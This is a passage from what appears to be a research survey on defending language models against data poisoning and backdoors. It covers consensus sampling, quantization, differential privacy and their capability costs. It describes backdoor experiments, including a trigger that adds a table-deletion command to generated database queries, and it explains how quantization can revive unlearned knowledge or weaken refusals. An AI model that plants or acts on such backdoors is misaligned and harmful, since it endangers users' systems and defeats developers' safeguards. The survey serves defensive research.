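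How often the method abstains depends on the overlap between the safe models, which is the total probability they share. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the method abstains with probability at most 0.9^R after R rounds. Twenty rounds reduce this limit to about 12%, but the risk can then be up to 20 times that of the safe models.

Models overlap very little on long answers, because two models rarely give similar probabilities to the same page of text. When Narang and colleagues tried consensus sampling on the sources with different prefixes, it abstained on all 64 requests. In the medical test, it answered at most 2 of 80 questions when they assumed only one safe model. When three of the four teachers were good and they set s to 3, it answered 78 and gave one bad answer. Abstention is much less of a problem when most sources are known to be sound.

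A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), reduces abstention by sometimes returning one of the rejected answers. For refusals, applying consensus to the decision instead of the wording may be a better remedy. Kalai and colleagues note that agreement and overlap are the same for binary decisions, so models that word their refusals differently could still agree to refuse.

### How strong a guarantee the minimum rule could have

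*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) presents an earlier version of the minimum rule, with a proof. To stop models from reproducing copyrighted texts, the method trains two models on separate halves of the data and gives each complete answer the lower of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. If each model recites its own memorised text half the time and the two otherwise behave identically, the combined model never recites either text.

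In general, the combination is at most 1/overlap times as likely to reproduce a text as the model that never saw it. In this example, the overlap is 0.5, so the factor is 2. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) points out that this kind of guarantee doesn't extend to many prompts used together. Consensus sampling has the same limitation, because its risk accumulates over repeated requests.

We can apply this reasoning to the minimum rule in MSCD, but the factors multiply from token to token. With an overlap of 0.9 at each of 100 tokens, the combined factor is about 38,000. A harmful answer that a clean teacher would give once in a million answers could appear in up to 3.8% of answers. This weak bound covers only the consensus rule, and no proof extends it to the student.

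A plain vote with one model per source would have a firmer guarantee. If four models agreed, corrupting one source could not change the result, but corrupting two could force a tie. MSCD did better than this against bad medical advice, but that result was measured on particular data and isn't guaranteed to hold elsewhere.

### Errors that the sources share

Agreement is useful only if the sources go wrong in different ways, and language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

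The same problem appears when models judge other models' answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a group of n is worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For ten open models ρ was 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were over 90% accurate, but ρ was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

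A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

These studies compared finished models, and none measured teachers that differ only in fine-tuning data. Such teachers start from the same base model, so they probably share even more errors. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of two judges that differed only in training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

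An attacker can also fake agreement by posing as several suppliers. With a quorum of three, three accounts are enough to establish a behaviour, however many honest sources there are. If all sources had to agree, the attacker would need to control every one, but a single account could block a useful behaviour. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that suppliers can be false, but did not test sources that adapt their data to a known consensus rule.

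Even honest suppliers may not be independent. If two of them used the same language model to write their examples, a hidden preference of that model could reach both teachers, and the consensus rule would count it as agreement between the sources.

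## Training and storing weights with fewer bits

Many developers already store weights with fewer bits to save memory, and unlike voting and consensus, this requires only one model. A rounded weight can take only a few values, so a small change in the training data may leave it unchanged. Whether this makes the model's behaviour more stable depends on when the rounding happens and how many weights the change in data affects.

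### One weight on a 4-bit grid

Language models usually store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization to N bits moves each weight to the nearest point on a much coarser grid. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give a standard formula:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

The step Δ is the distance between neighbouring grid points, and max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the group that shares the grid. If max|w| is 0.8, the step is 0.1 with 4 bits and 0.00625 with 8 bits. The table shows what happens to a weight of 0.32 if fine-tuning raises it slightly before rounding.

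| Weight before rounding | Change from fine-tuning | 4-bit value | 8-bit value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | none | 0.3 | 0.31875 |
| 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.3375 |
| 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.3625 |

On the 4-bit grid, the change of 0.02 doesn't affect the rounded weight, but the change of 0.04 crosses the boundary at 0.35 and moves it by 0.1. The starting position matters as much as the size of the change. A move from 0.26 to 0.34 leaves the rounded weight at 0.3, while a move from 0.349 to 0.351 changes it from 0.3 to 0.4.

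As with the rounded mean, if a weight is equally likely to start anywhere between two boundaries, a change of size d moves it across a boundary with probability d/Δ, and the average movement stays the same. If the 4-bit values are 0.1 apart and fine-tuning moves every weight in a model by 0.0001, about one weight in 1,000 changes its 4-bit value, and each of those values changes by 0.1.

In a model with 7 billion weights, about 7 million would change. If their effects on an answer added up, the randomness would mostly cancel out, and the 4-bit model would show nearly the full effect of fine-tuning. Rounding can therefore leave 99.9% of weights unchanged without erasing what the model learned. A small change confined to a few weights is more likely to disappear completely.

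### Rounding during training

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes post-training quantization, which trains at full precision and then rounds the finished weights, from quantized training, which accounts for the rounding during training and usually gives better results.

Quantization-aware training is a common form of quantized training. The model computes its answers with rounded weights, but training keeps a full-precision copy of every weight and updates that copy. Rounding gives no useful gradient, because the rounded value is constant between boundaries and jumps at each one, so the procedure usually ignores the rounding step when computing gradients.

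A developer can also store the weights on the coarse grid throughout training, with no finer copy. Suppose a weight is 0.3, the grid spacing is 0.1 and each training step adds 0.02. Ordinary rounding returns 0.32 to 0.3, so the weight stays the same even after 1,000 such steps. Training this way would discard small updates from useful data as well as from poisoned data.

One common way to avoid this problem is to keep a full-precision copy of the weight. The copy moves to 0.32, 0.34 and then 0.36, so its rounded value becomes 0.4 after the third step. Another is stochastic rounding, which chooses randomly between the two nearest grid points, favouring the closer one. It rounds 0.32 to 0.3 with probability 80% and to 0.4 with probability 20%, so the average is 0.32. Both methods let small updates add up, including those from poisoned examples, so training in low precision does not by itself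 make a model insensitive to weak influences.

Even without these methods, a coarse grid does not cap the influence of a single example. If the clean examples in a batch would together raise the weight by 0.049, rounding discards the update. A poisoned example that adds another 0.002 pushes the update past the halfway point, and the weight moves by 0.1. DP-SGD is designed to prevent one example from having such a decisive effect.

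### Safety fixes that rounding undoes

Rounding can also erase a correction that developers want to keep. The clearest evidence comes from unlearning, which is meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning on news articles and the Harry Potter books. With methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

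Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the updates. One unlearning benchmark used a peak learning rate of 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 for training Llama 3 8B. Most weights therefore stay close to their old values and still round to the same grid points. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that an 8-bit grid is often fine enough to preserve the changes.

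This is probably only part of the explanation, because many small changes can survive rounding on average. Rounding also moves nearly every weight, often much further than unlearning did. If the model forgets only within a narrow range of weight values, that movement could bring the knowledge back even if the unlearning update partly survives.

Work on remedies supports both explanations. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates larger changes in a few layers, so more of the changed weights cross a boundary. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead looks for weights that can be slightly disturbed with little effect on forgetting. Its method consistently reduced the return of forgotten knowledge at 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues also tried larger learning rates for selected parts of the model, but found the results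 very sensitive to the settings.

Rounding could also undo light safety training. If a model learned a backdoor through large weight updates in pretraining and developers suppressed it with gentle fine-tuning, rounding might remove the suppression and leave the backdoor. This is an inference from research on unlearning facts and passages of text, and it would need a direct test.

### Poisoned data and quantized models

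Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Neural Networks Quantization against Data Poisoning Attacks*, took poisoned data from existing attacks designed for full-precision networks and used it against quantized networks. The attacks often became largely ineffective. According to Hussain, Alipour and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the Effects of Quantization on Trojans in Code LLMs*, this was true of both post-training quantization and quantization-aware training, particularly with fewer bits.

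Lu and colleagues then designed attacks specifically for quantized networks. These did more damage in several settings, with improvements of up to 90%. Much of the apparent protection may therefore come from a mismatch between the attack and the network, which an attacker who knows about the quantization can correct. The tests measured loss of overall accuracy, so they don't show whether quantization helps against a backdoor that affects only rare inputs.

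Hussain and colleagues tested a backdoor by fine-tuning Llama-2-7b, a general language model, and CodeLlama-7b, a version trained further on code, to turn questions into database queries. Half of the 62,861 training examples contained an eight-word trigger and an answer with an added command to delete a database table. The researchers reduced precision either when loading the model for fine-tuning or when loading the fine-tuned model for use. The table below gives the attack success rate on 1,024 test questions with the trigger.

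| Model | When precision was reduced | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | before fine-tuning | 26.5% | 36.5% | 11.7% |
| Llama-2 | before use | 26.5% | 27.8% | 23.7% |
| Code Llama | before fine-tuning | 78.5% | 31.3% | 31.9% |
| Code Llama | before use | 78.5% | 76.5% | 56.4% |

Using fewer bits for the weights before fine-tuning made the attack on Code Llama much less successful, but the results for Llama-2 were mixed. The attack on Llama-2 became more successful at 8 bits and less successful at 4 bits. At 4 bits, however, the model also got much worse at its task. On clean questions, one measure of similarity between its queries and the correct ones fell from 87.3% to 57.7%. A model that writes poor queries may also fail to write the attacker's command. Code Llama's queries improved slightly on the same measure, from 69.9% to 76.1%.

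Half of the training data was poisoned, so the experiment provides little evidence about small changes in training data. The new behaviour was stored in a low-rank adapter, which this kind of training normally keeps at higher precision, so the results mainly concern how well an adapter learns and works alongside rounded weights. They don't show what happens when a model must store the poison's effect in a few bits.

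Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, found that image models with few bits resisted very small pixel changes better than full-precision models. However, attacks that placed a conspicuous patch on the image still often had success rates above 50% at 2 bits. Both kinds of attack changed the image, not the training data, so these results do not settle whether using fewer bits makes a model more stable under small changes in training data either.

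### Fewer bits and memorization

Fewer bits per weight leave less room for information about the training data, so they might reduce how much a model memorizes about each example. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this room by training small models on random sequences of tokens, which have no general patterns to learn and can be predicted well only by memorizing them. They calculated how many bits each trained model would save in a compressed copy of its training data, and increased the amount of data until the saving stopped growing.

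Models could memorize an average of 3.51 bits of data per weight when trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 bits when trained with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision raised capacity by only 9%. Most of the bits in a 16-bit or 32-bit weight therefore don't store memorized data. This comparison doesn't show what would happen at 4 bits.

Morris and colleagues also prove that the total amount a model memorizes about independent examples cannot exceed the information in its weights. This limits the average per example, but the model can still memorize much more than the average about one example.

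A backdoor needs very little of a model's storage capacity. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiments of Souly and colleagues contained roughly 420,000 tokens, which would take 6.7 million bits to store at 16 bits per token. Their smallest model, with 600 million parameters, could hold about 2.1 billion bits at 3.51 bits per weight. The documents would fill about 0.3% of that, and the model could learn to produce gibberish after a trigger without memorizing them. Even at one bit per weight, the model would have ample room.

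In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (2026) measured how much memorized text survives post-training quantization. Sasi used Pythia, a family of open models with published lists of the sequences each model had memorized, and gave a model the first 32 tokens of a sequence to check whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. The table compares quantized models with the same models at higher precision. It measures capability by how well the models predict other text, using the ratio of the higher-precision model's perplexity to the quantized model's.

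| Parameters | Exact recall kept, 8 bits | Exact recall kept, 4 bits | Capability kept, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 97% | 39% | 71% |
| 410 million | 97% | 27% | 58% |
| 1 billion | 99.5% | 72% | 96% |

Recall fell faster than capability in every case, but the largest model still reproduced most of its memorized sequences at 4 bits. Two other 4-bit formats preserved 55% and 60% of them. Sasi concludes that larger models retain more of what they memorized. That trend is uncertain because there were only three model sizes, and retention fell from the first to the second.

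Exact recall is also a strict test, because a single wrong token counts as failure. If each token had a 99% chance of staying correct, independently of the others, only about 72% of the 32-token sequences would still be recalled exactly. A backdoor that depends on one choice at the start of an answer could be much harder to erase than a memorized passage.

### Counting the possible models

Fewer bits can also improve a generalization bound, which is a mathematical limit on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. There are at most 2^(bN) possible models with N weights of b bits each. With fewer possible models, it is less likely that one fits the training data well by luck. The proof for the Ladder leaderboard uses a similar count of possible response histories.

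Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, apply this idea to language models. For a model trained on D tokens, the main quantity is

C ≈ (N/D) · b · ln 2.

Their bound on the average gap between training loss and loss on new tokens is

C · ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap.

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token. The quantization gap is the extra training loss caused by rounding. Fewer bits reduce C but can increase this gap, so the best bound balances the two.

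Finzi and colleagues estimate a bound of about 1.8 for 20 training tokens per weight, 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000. The training loss is about 2 on the same scale, so the bound is loose but still somewhat informative.

The bound does not limit the influence of one training example. Like average stability, it concerns average loss, so it can miss a backdoor. It also assumes that new tokens follow the same distribution as the training data, which is not true if an attacker has changed only the training data.

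A learner with very few possible results can still be sensitive to a single example. Suppose it stores only the more common label in its training data, "refuse" or "comply". If the labels are evenly split, one additional example decides the result.

### When random rounding gives differential privacy

Deterministic rounding does not give differential privacy unless replacing one example can never change the rounded result. If replacing one example moves a value from 0.349 to 0.351, then on a grid with spacing 0.1, the probability of reporting 0.4 rises from 0 to 1. Multiplying the original probability by e^ε still gives 0, so the definition holds only if δ is 1, which provides no privacy guarantee.

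Stochastic rounding has the same problem in a milder form. It never rounds 0.3 to 0.4, but it rounds 0.302 to 0.4 about 2% of the time. If changing one example can move a value from 0.3 to 0.302, δ must be at least 0.02, whatever the value of ε. Replacing one of n numbers between 0 and 1 can move their mean by as much as 1/n, so if the mean is rounded to a grid with spacing w, δ must be at least 1/(n·w) in the worst case. This is larger than 1/n for any useful grid, and so well above the usual choice of δ.

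Random quantization does give differential privacy if every possible result remains sufficiently likely whatever the data. A one-bit method can achieve this. Clip a number x to the range from −C to C, where C is now a clipping threshold. Then report C with probability

1/2 + (x/2C) · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1),

and report −C otherwise. With ε = 1, the probability of either report is always between 27% and 73%. More generally, no change in x can multiply the probability of a report by more than e^ε, so the method satisfies the definition with δ = 0. It extends the randomized response used for preference labels to numbers, and the developer can correct the average in the same way.

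A gradient contains one number for every weight. In the simplest accounting, which adds the ε values, reporting 1,000 numbers from one example with ε = 1 each gives a total ε of 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection. Keeping the total small requires either much more noise per number or far fewer numbers.

Developers can also train with DP-SGD first and round the weights afterwards. Any calculation on a private result keeps the same guarantee, provided it does not use the private data again. The 4-bit model is therefore at least as private as the model before rounding, but the protection comes from the noise in training. Some quantization methods use a calibration dataset to choose the rounded values, and the original guarantee does not cover that data.

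### Refusals after quantization

Quantization can change a refusal even when the training data stay the same. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove that changing the weights can alter a decision only if

margin ≤ √2 · L · |change in weights|.

The margin is how far the correct option's score is above the next highest, and L limits how fast the scores can change as the weights change. The result applies whether the weights change because of rounding or different training data. A wide margin helps in both cases, but the guarantee can be weak for a large model because many small changes add up. With 7 billion weights and a grid spacing of 0.01, the total rounding error can have a length of about 420.

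Experiments also link flipped decisions to narrow margins. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tested a model that outputs decisions instead of text. In pairs of one decision that flipped after rounding and one that did not, the flipped decision had the smaller original margin 72% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of rounding. On public test sets, 59% of margins were below one, compared with 4% on the model's own family of data. Rounding may therefore be most likely to change a refusal when the request is rare or unfamiliar.

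In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and found that 4-bit quantization increased harmful compliance in one and reduced it in another. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content in 18.0% of cases at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits. On ordinary jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak more often at 4 bits, so it had not simply become better at recognising danger. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

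Kaya shuffled the rounding errors or replaced them with random noise to test whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects. The average change was close to zero across six such versions of each of the two affected models. Reversing the sign of the real error moved the estimated effect in the opposite direction, although neither reversed result was significant by itself. The direction of the change therefore depended on the particular pattern of rounding errors. With 8 bits, individual answers still changed, but the overall rates did not shift significantly.

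Larger drops in refusal rate can occur without a visible loss of quality. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and precision. In ten of them, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while a measure of answer quality improved or fell by little more than two points. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, which choose the rounded weights using calibration data.

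The two studies got different results even for the same model, Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ each reduced its refusal rate by more than 20 points, while Kaya found no significant change with AWQ and slightly less compliance with GPTQ. The studies used different prompts and quantized versions, so a safety result for one version may not apply to another, even with the same number of bits.

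Averages across models can hide changes in individual models. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), the average refusal rate on safe prompts was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits, but the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in one model and fell by 15.2 in another.

All of these refusal studies rounded the weights of finished models and kept the training data fixed, so they don't test whether a quantized model responds less to a changed training example. They show that developers need to test the exact version they release, especially since an attacker can create a model whose harmful behaviour appears only after quantization.

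## What coarser learning costs in capability

Limiting how much a model can learn from any one example makes it less accurate on cases that appear only once in the training data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, calculates how large this loss of accuracy must be.

### Why rare cases need memorization

Suppose 1,000 unusual kinds of request each make up one in 10,000 of the requests a model receives, or 10% in total. The right response to each kind is either to refuse or to comply, and only examples of that kind show which. In a random training set of 10,000 requests, about 37% of these kinds never appear, 37% appear once and 26% appear more often. A learner that remembers every example has to guess only on the kinds it never saw, and it gets half of those wrong, which is 1.8% of all requests. A learner that cannot learn from a single example must also guess on the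 kinds that appeared once, so its error doubles to 3.7%.

Feldman counts a label as memorized if the model predicts it after training on the example but probably wouldn't have otherwise. Some memorization is wasted, because many one-off examples come from cases that will practically never recur. But a single example isn't enough to distinguish a case that comes up once in 10,000 requests from one that comes up once in 10 million, so a learner has to memorize both kinds to get the more common ones right. For the same reason, it has to memorize some wrong labels, and it would also memorize an attacker's single example about a rare request.

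The main theorem puts a price on each one-off example that a learner fails to fit:

error ≥ best possible error + τ · (number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong).

The errors and the number are averages over many training sets, and τ is the average frequency of a case that has appeared exactly once (a one-off). Feldman evaluates this for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common case is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 cases, 50,000 examples and ten possible labels, about 17% of the examples are one-offs, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. A learner that can only guess their labels gets 90% of them wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points to a best possible error of about 15%.

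Differential privacy directly limits memorization. If the best guess at a one-off example's label, made without training on that example, is right with probability p, a private learner that trains on it is right with probability at most e^ε·p + δ. With ten equally likely labels and a negligible δ, the limit is 27% at ε = 1 and 74% at ε = 2. Above about ε = 2.3, the bound exceeds 100%, so it can't explain accuracy losses at ε = 8. Uniform stability imposes a similar limit. If training on one example can change the probability of any prediction by at most γ, it can raise the chance of labeling that example correctly by at most γ.

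According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), experiments on images and text support Feldman's theory, but it is unclear how far its results extend to typical datasets. The theory assumes that many rare cases have labels the learner cannot infer from the rest of the data. A language model can often infer the right answer to an unusual request from similar requests, and coarser learning then reduces its capability less.

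### How many bits an accurate model must store

Memorizing a label takes very little information, but some tasks require a model to store much of the example itself. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) measures excess memorization, the information a model holds about its particular training examples beyond what it has learned about their source.

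In the simplest task, each example is a list of d numbers. The learner sees n examples clustered around an unknown centre and must distinguish new examples from the same cluster from background noise. Any two examples from the cluster have a correlation of only about 1/√d in each coordinate, but this adds up to a clear signal over all d coordinates, so a single example is enough for an accurate classifier.

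But because the correlation is weak, each bit the model stores about a training example provides only about 1/d bits about a new one. Classifying the new example accurately takes a roughly constant amount of information about it, so a model that has seen one example must store about d bits of it. With n examples, the requirement falls to about d/n bits, ignoring constants. Ten examples of a rare case therefore reduce the necessary memorization to about a tenth of what one example requires.

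How fast the requirement falls depends on the task. When the coordinates can only be +1 or −1, it again falls roughly as d/n, but it almost disappears once n exceeds √d by a logarithmic factor, because the learner can then reconstruct the centre. In a third task, all the examples share fixed values in a small hidden set of coordinates, and each further example divides the requirement by about four. Feldman and colleagues give simple algorithms that nearly match these bounds.

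The bounds assume that the centre is random and the signal is spread thinly over many coordinates. For the last two tasks, they also assume that there are few examples relative to d. Feldman and colleagues argue by analogy that language models face similar problems, because they represent related text as nearby points and many of the resulting clusters are rare. They do not measure this on a language model. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) also cites work showing that we should not interpret the necessity of memorization too broadly.

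Arbitrary facts are a clearer case, since no rule can replace remembering them. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider a world in which a tiny, random share of all plausible statements is true. If a model retains b bits per fact and accepts every true statement, it must also accept at least a fraction 2^(−b) of the false ones. With three bits for each person's birthday, for example, it would accept at least about 45 of the 364 wrong dates. A stricter threshold for accepting statements doesn't remove the problem, because it also rejects true ones.

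### A language model trained privately from the start

Google's VaultGemma shows how much capability a model loses when training strictly limits the influence of each example. Google used DP-SGD for all of the one-billion-parameter model's pretraining, with ε at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. *VaultGemma* (2025) compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages.

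| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |

VaultGemma's developers say it is about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. It lost the most on general knowledge, where many questions depend on a fact that may appear only a few times in the training data. It lost only three points on questions about social situations.

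In return, VaultGemma showed no detectable memorization. The team gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it reproduced the next 50, exactly or with up to 10% of the text altered. Every non-private Gemma model reproduced some passages.

The privacy guarantee treats every sequence as a separate example, so it is weaker for repeated documents. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. If the document fits in one sequence, changing all seven copies weakens the bound from a factor of e² (about 7.4) to e¹⁴ (about 1.2 million).

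The comparison with Gemma 3 doesn't isolate the effect of private training on capability, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and older training recipe. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) compared VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which used the same data mixture but has about twice as many parameters. They asked each model to write Wikipedia articles and used another model to check each claim against the real article.

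| Topic of the articles | Correct claims, VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43.2% | 49.4% | 51.9% |
| Science | 39.5% | 50.3% | 50.4% |
| Random selection | 22.0% | 28.7% | 26.6% |

VaultGemma was less accurate in every case. On the science articles it did no better than GPT-2, even though those articles are newer than GPT-2. Its smaller size may explain part of the gap to Gemma 2 2B, but VaultGemma is the same size as Gemma 3 1B. The gap is therefore probably due largely to private training, although the models compared here also differ in other ways.

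### What larger batches, more data and more computing power buy back

DP-SGD divides its noisy sum of gradients by the batch size, so larger batches reduce the noise in the average gradient. VaultGemma used a noise multiplier of 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 sequences. Across its billion weights, the noise in the average gradient had a total length of about 4% of the clipping threshold. With the same multiplier and batches of 1,000 sequences, the noise would have been about 19 times the threshold, making the gradient almost undetectable.

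With larger batches, each example takes part in more updates, so the noise multiplier has to rise to keep ε the same. In the language experiments of *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026), doubling the batch size still reduced the noise in the average gradient by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9. Even so, the privacy noise was 26 to 192 times as large as a bound on the ordinary randomness from choosing a batch. With more training data, each example can take part in a smaller share of the updates, which lowers the noise needed for the same ε.

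In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT models, which fill in missing words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and at 18 levels of noise. They fitted the loss as a function of model size, number of training steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. This let them estimate how best to allocate a given amount of computation for any ε and dataset size.

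Private training works best with much smaller models than ordinary training does. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, whereas the best ordinary model has about 10 billion. Private training uses the rest of the computation for larger batches. Ordinary training is most efficient with about 20 tokens per parameter, but private training with ε between 1 and 10 typically needs 1,000 to 100,000. VaultGemma was trained on about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly 53,000 per parameter, which took about four passes through its dataset of 13 trillion tokens.

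Extra computation eventually helps very little. With 100 million training sequences and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues found that the loss hardly improved beyond about 10²⁰ operations, where the best model had 114 million parameters. Further progress required more data or a larger ε. They estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

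The laws were fitted to language models with at most 778 million parameters, of a different kind from today's chatbots. However, the VaultGemma team adapted the method and predicted the final loss to within 1%. The laws also offer some hope for defending against a fixed number of poisoned documents. With a larger dataset, developers can keep the same limit on each example's influence while adding less noise, so the reduction in capability should shrink as datasets grow, provided that developers also increase the computation.

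Fine-tuning usually offers much less data than pretraining, and its price varies greatly between tasks. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports these accuracies for Llama 3.2 1B:

| Task | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news into four topics | 90.1% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 79.5% | 48.3% | 46.2% |

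Guessing would be right a third of the time on the second task. In the backdoor test on film reviews, by contrast, private training at ε = 8 lowered scores by at most two points. On both tasks in the table, introducing privacy at ε = 8 lowered scores far more than tightening it from ε = 8 to ε = 3, so a developer who accepts the first loss can get a stricter guarantee with little further loss.

### Rare facts and small groups

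Ramesh and colleagues also tested whether private fine-tuning can teach a model new facts. They trained GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that mostly did not exist when its original training data were collected. Before this, 32.9% of the claims in the articles it wrote on those topics were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share to 37.7%. After private fine-tuning, it was 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8.

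The private models made false statements in place of the facts they had failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads the probability of the next token over more candidates, which makes wrong answers more likely.

To test how often a fact must appear for a model to learn it, researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Each fact appeared between one and 60 times per pass through the data, for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. With noise at ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in total. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass.

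The long-tail argument does not imply such a large loss, because differential privacy at ε = 13 would allow a learner to recall a one-off fact almost perfectly. The loss comes from DP-SGD's method of adding noise to every weight at every step, whether or not an attacker has changed anything. A better private method might recover some of these facts. The thresholds also depend on the ratio of noise to batch size, so they may differ in a large pretraining run.

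Small groups lose more accuracy for the same reason that rare facts do. In one of Feldman's examples, a dataset contains 50,000 examples from one group and 10,000 from another. Each group has 5,000 different cases, like the same range of requests in two languages. The learner is limited so that training on an example raises the chance of predicting its label correctly by at most one half. This limit adds at least 1.5 percentage points to the error for the larger group and 3.5 points for the smaller one. If two groups are the same size, the one with more varied cases also loses more.

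Feldman notes that other researchers' experiments on real models found the same pattern with both differential privacy and compression, with the largest losses on atypical examples. A developer could loosen the limit for the smaller group, but that would weaken protection where correct examples are fewest and an attacker may need the least poison to outnumber them.

### Splitting the data

When developers train models on separate shards and combine their predictions by vote, each model learns from less data, and a rare example reaches only one of them. In Feldman's model with 5,000 cases, reducing the training set from 50,000 to 10,000 examples raises the best possible error from 1.8% to 11.3%. Splitting 50,000 examples into five shards puts each model in roughly that position.

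Voting can correct mistakes that the models make independently, but it cannot recover a fact that only one of them has seen. The majority rule that keeps a few poisoned examples from changing a decision also keeps a few correct examples from changing it. Suppose each of 50 models complies with a certain dangerous request unless its own shard contains an example of refusing it. The vote then produces a refusal only if at least 26 shards contain such an example. If a hash distributes the examples at random, reaching 26 shards takes about 36 differently worded examples on average. With 501 shards, reaching a majority takes about 350.

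This is a worst case, because models can often work out the right answer from related examples or from what they learned in pretraining. Measured losses vary by task. In results Feldman cites, the noisy vote of Papernot and colleagues recognised handwritten digits with 98% accuracy, compared with 99.2% for a model trained normally. On photographs of house numbers, it reached 82.7%, compared with 92.8%. Part of that loss comes from the noise added for privacy, but DPA, which adds none, also lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the number of shards grew.

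### Training in four bits

Training with fewer bits reduces accuracy far less than private training does. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained two models on a trillion tokens each with NVFP4, a 4-bit format for Nvidia's chips. Compared with training in BF16, the usual 16-bit baseline, the final training loss was less than 1.2% higher for a model with 8 billion parameters and less than 0.81% higher for one with 30 billion parameters, which uses about 3 billion of them for each token.

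These runs kept the last 15% of the layers in 16 bits. When every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model used 4 bits, training became unstable after about 300 billion tokens. Short tests can miss such problems, and the ranking of the 4-bit methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens.

Other results are similar:

- *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss was slightly higher than that of an 8-bit version, but its scores on other tasks were largely the same. Switching to higher precision near the end of training narrowed the gap in loss.
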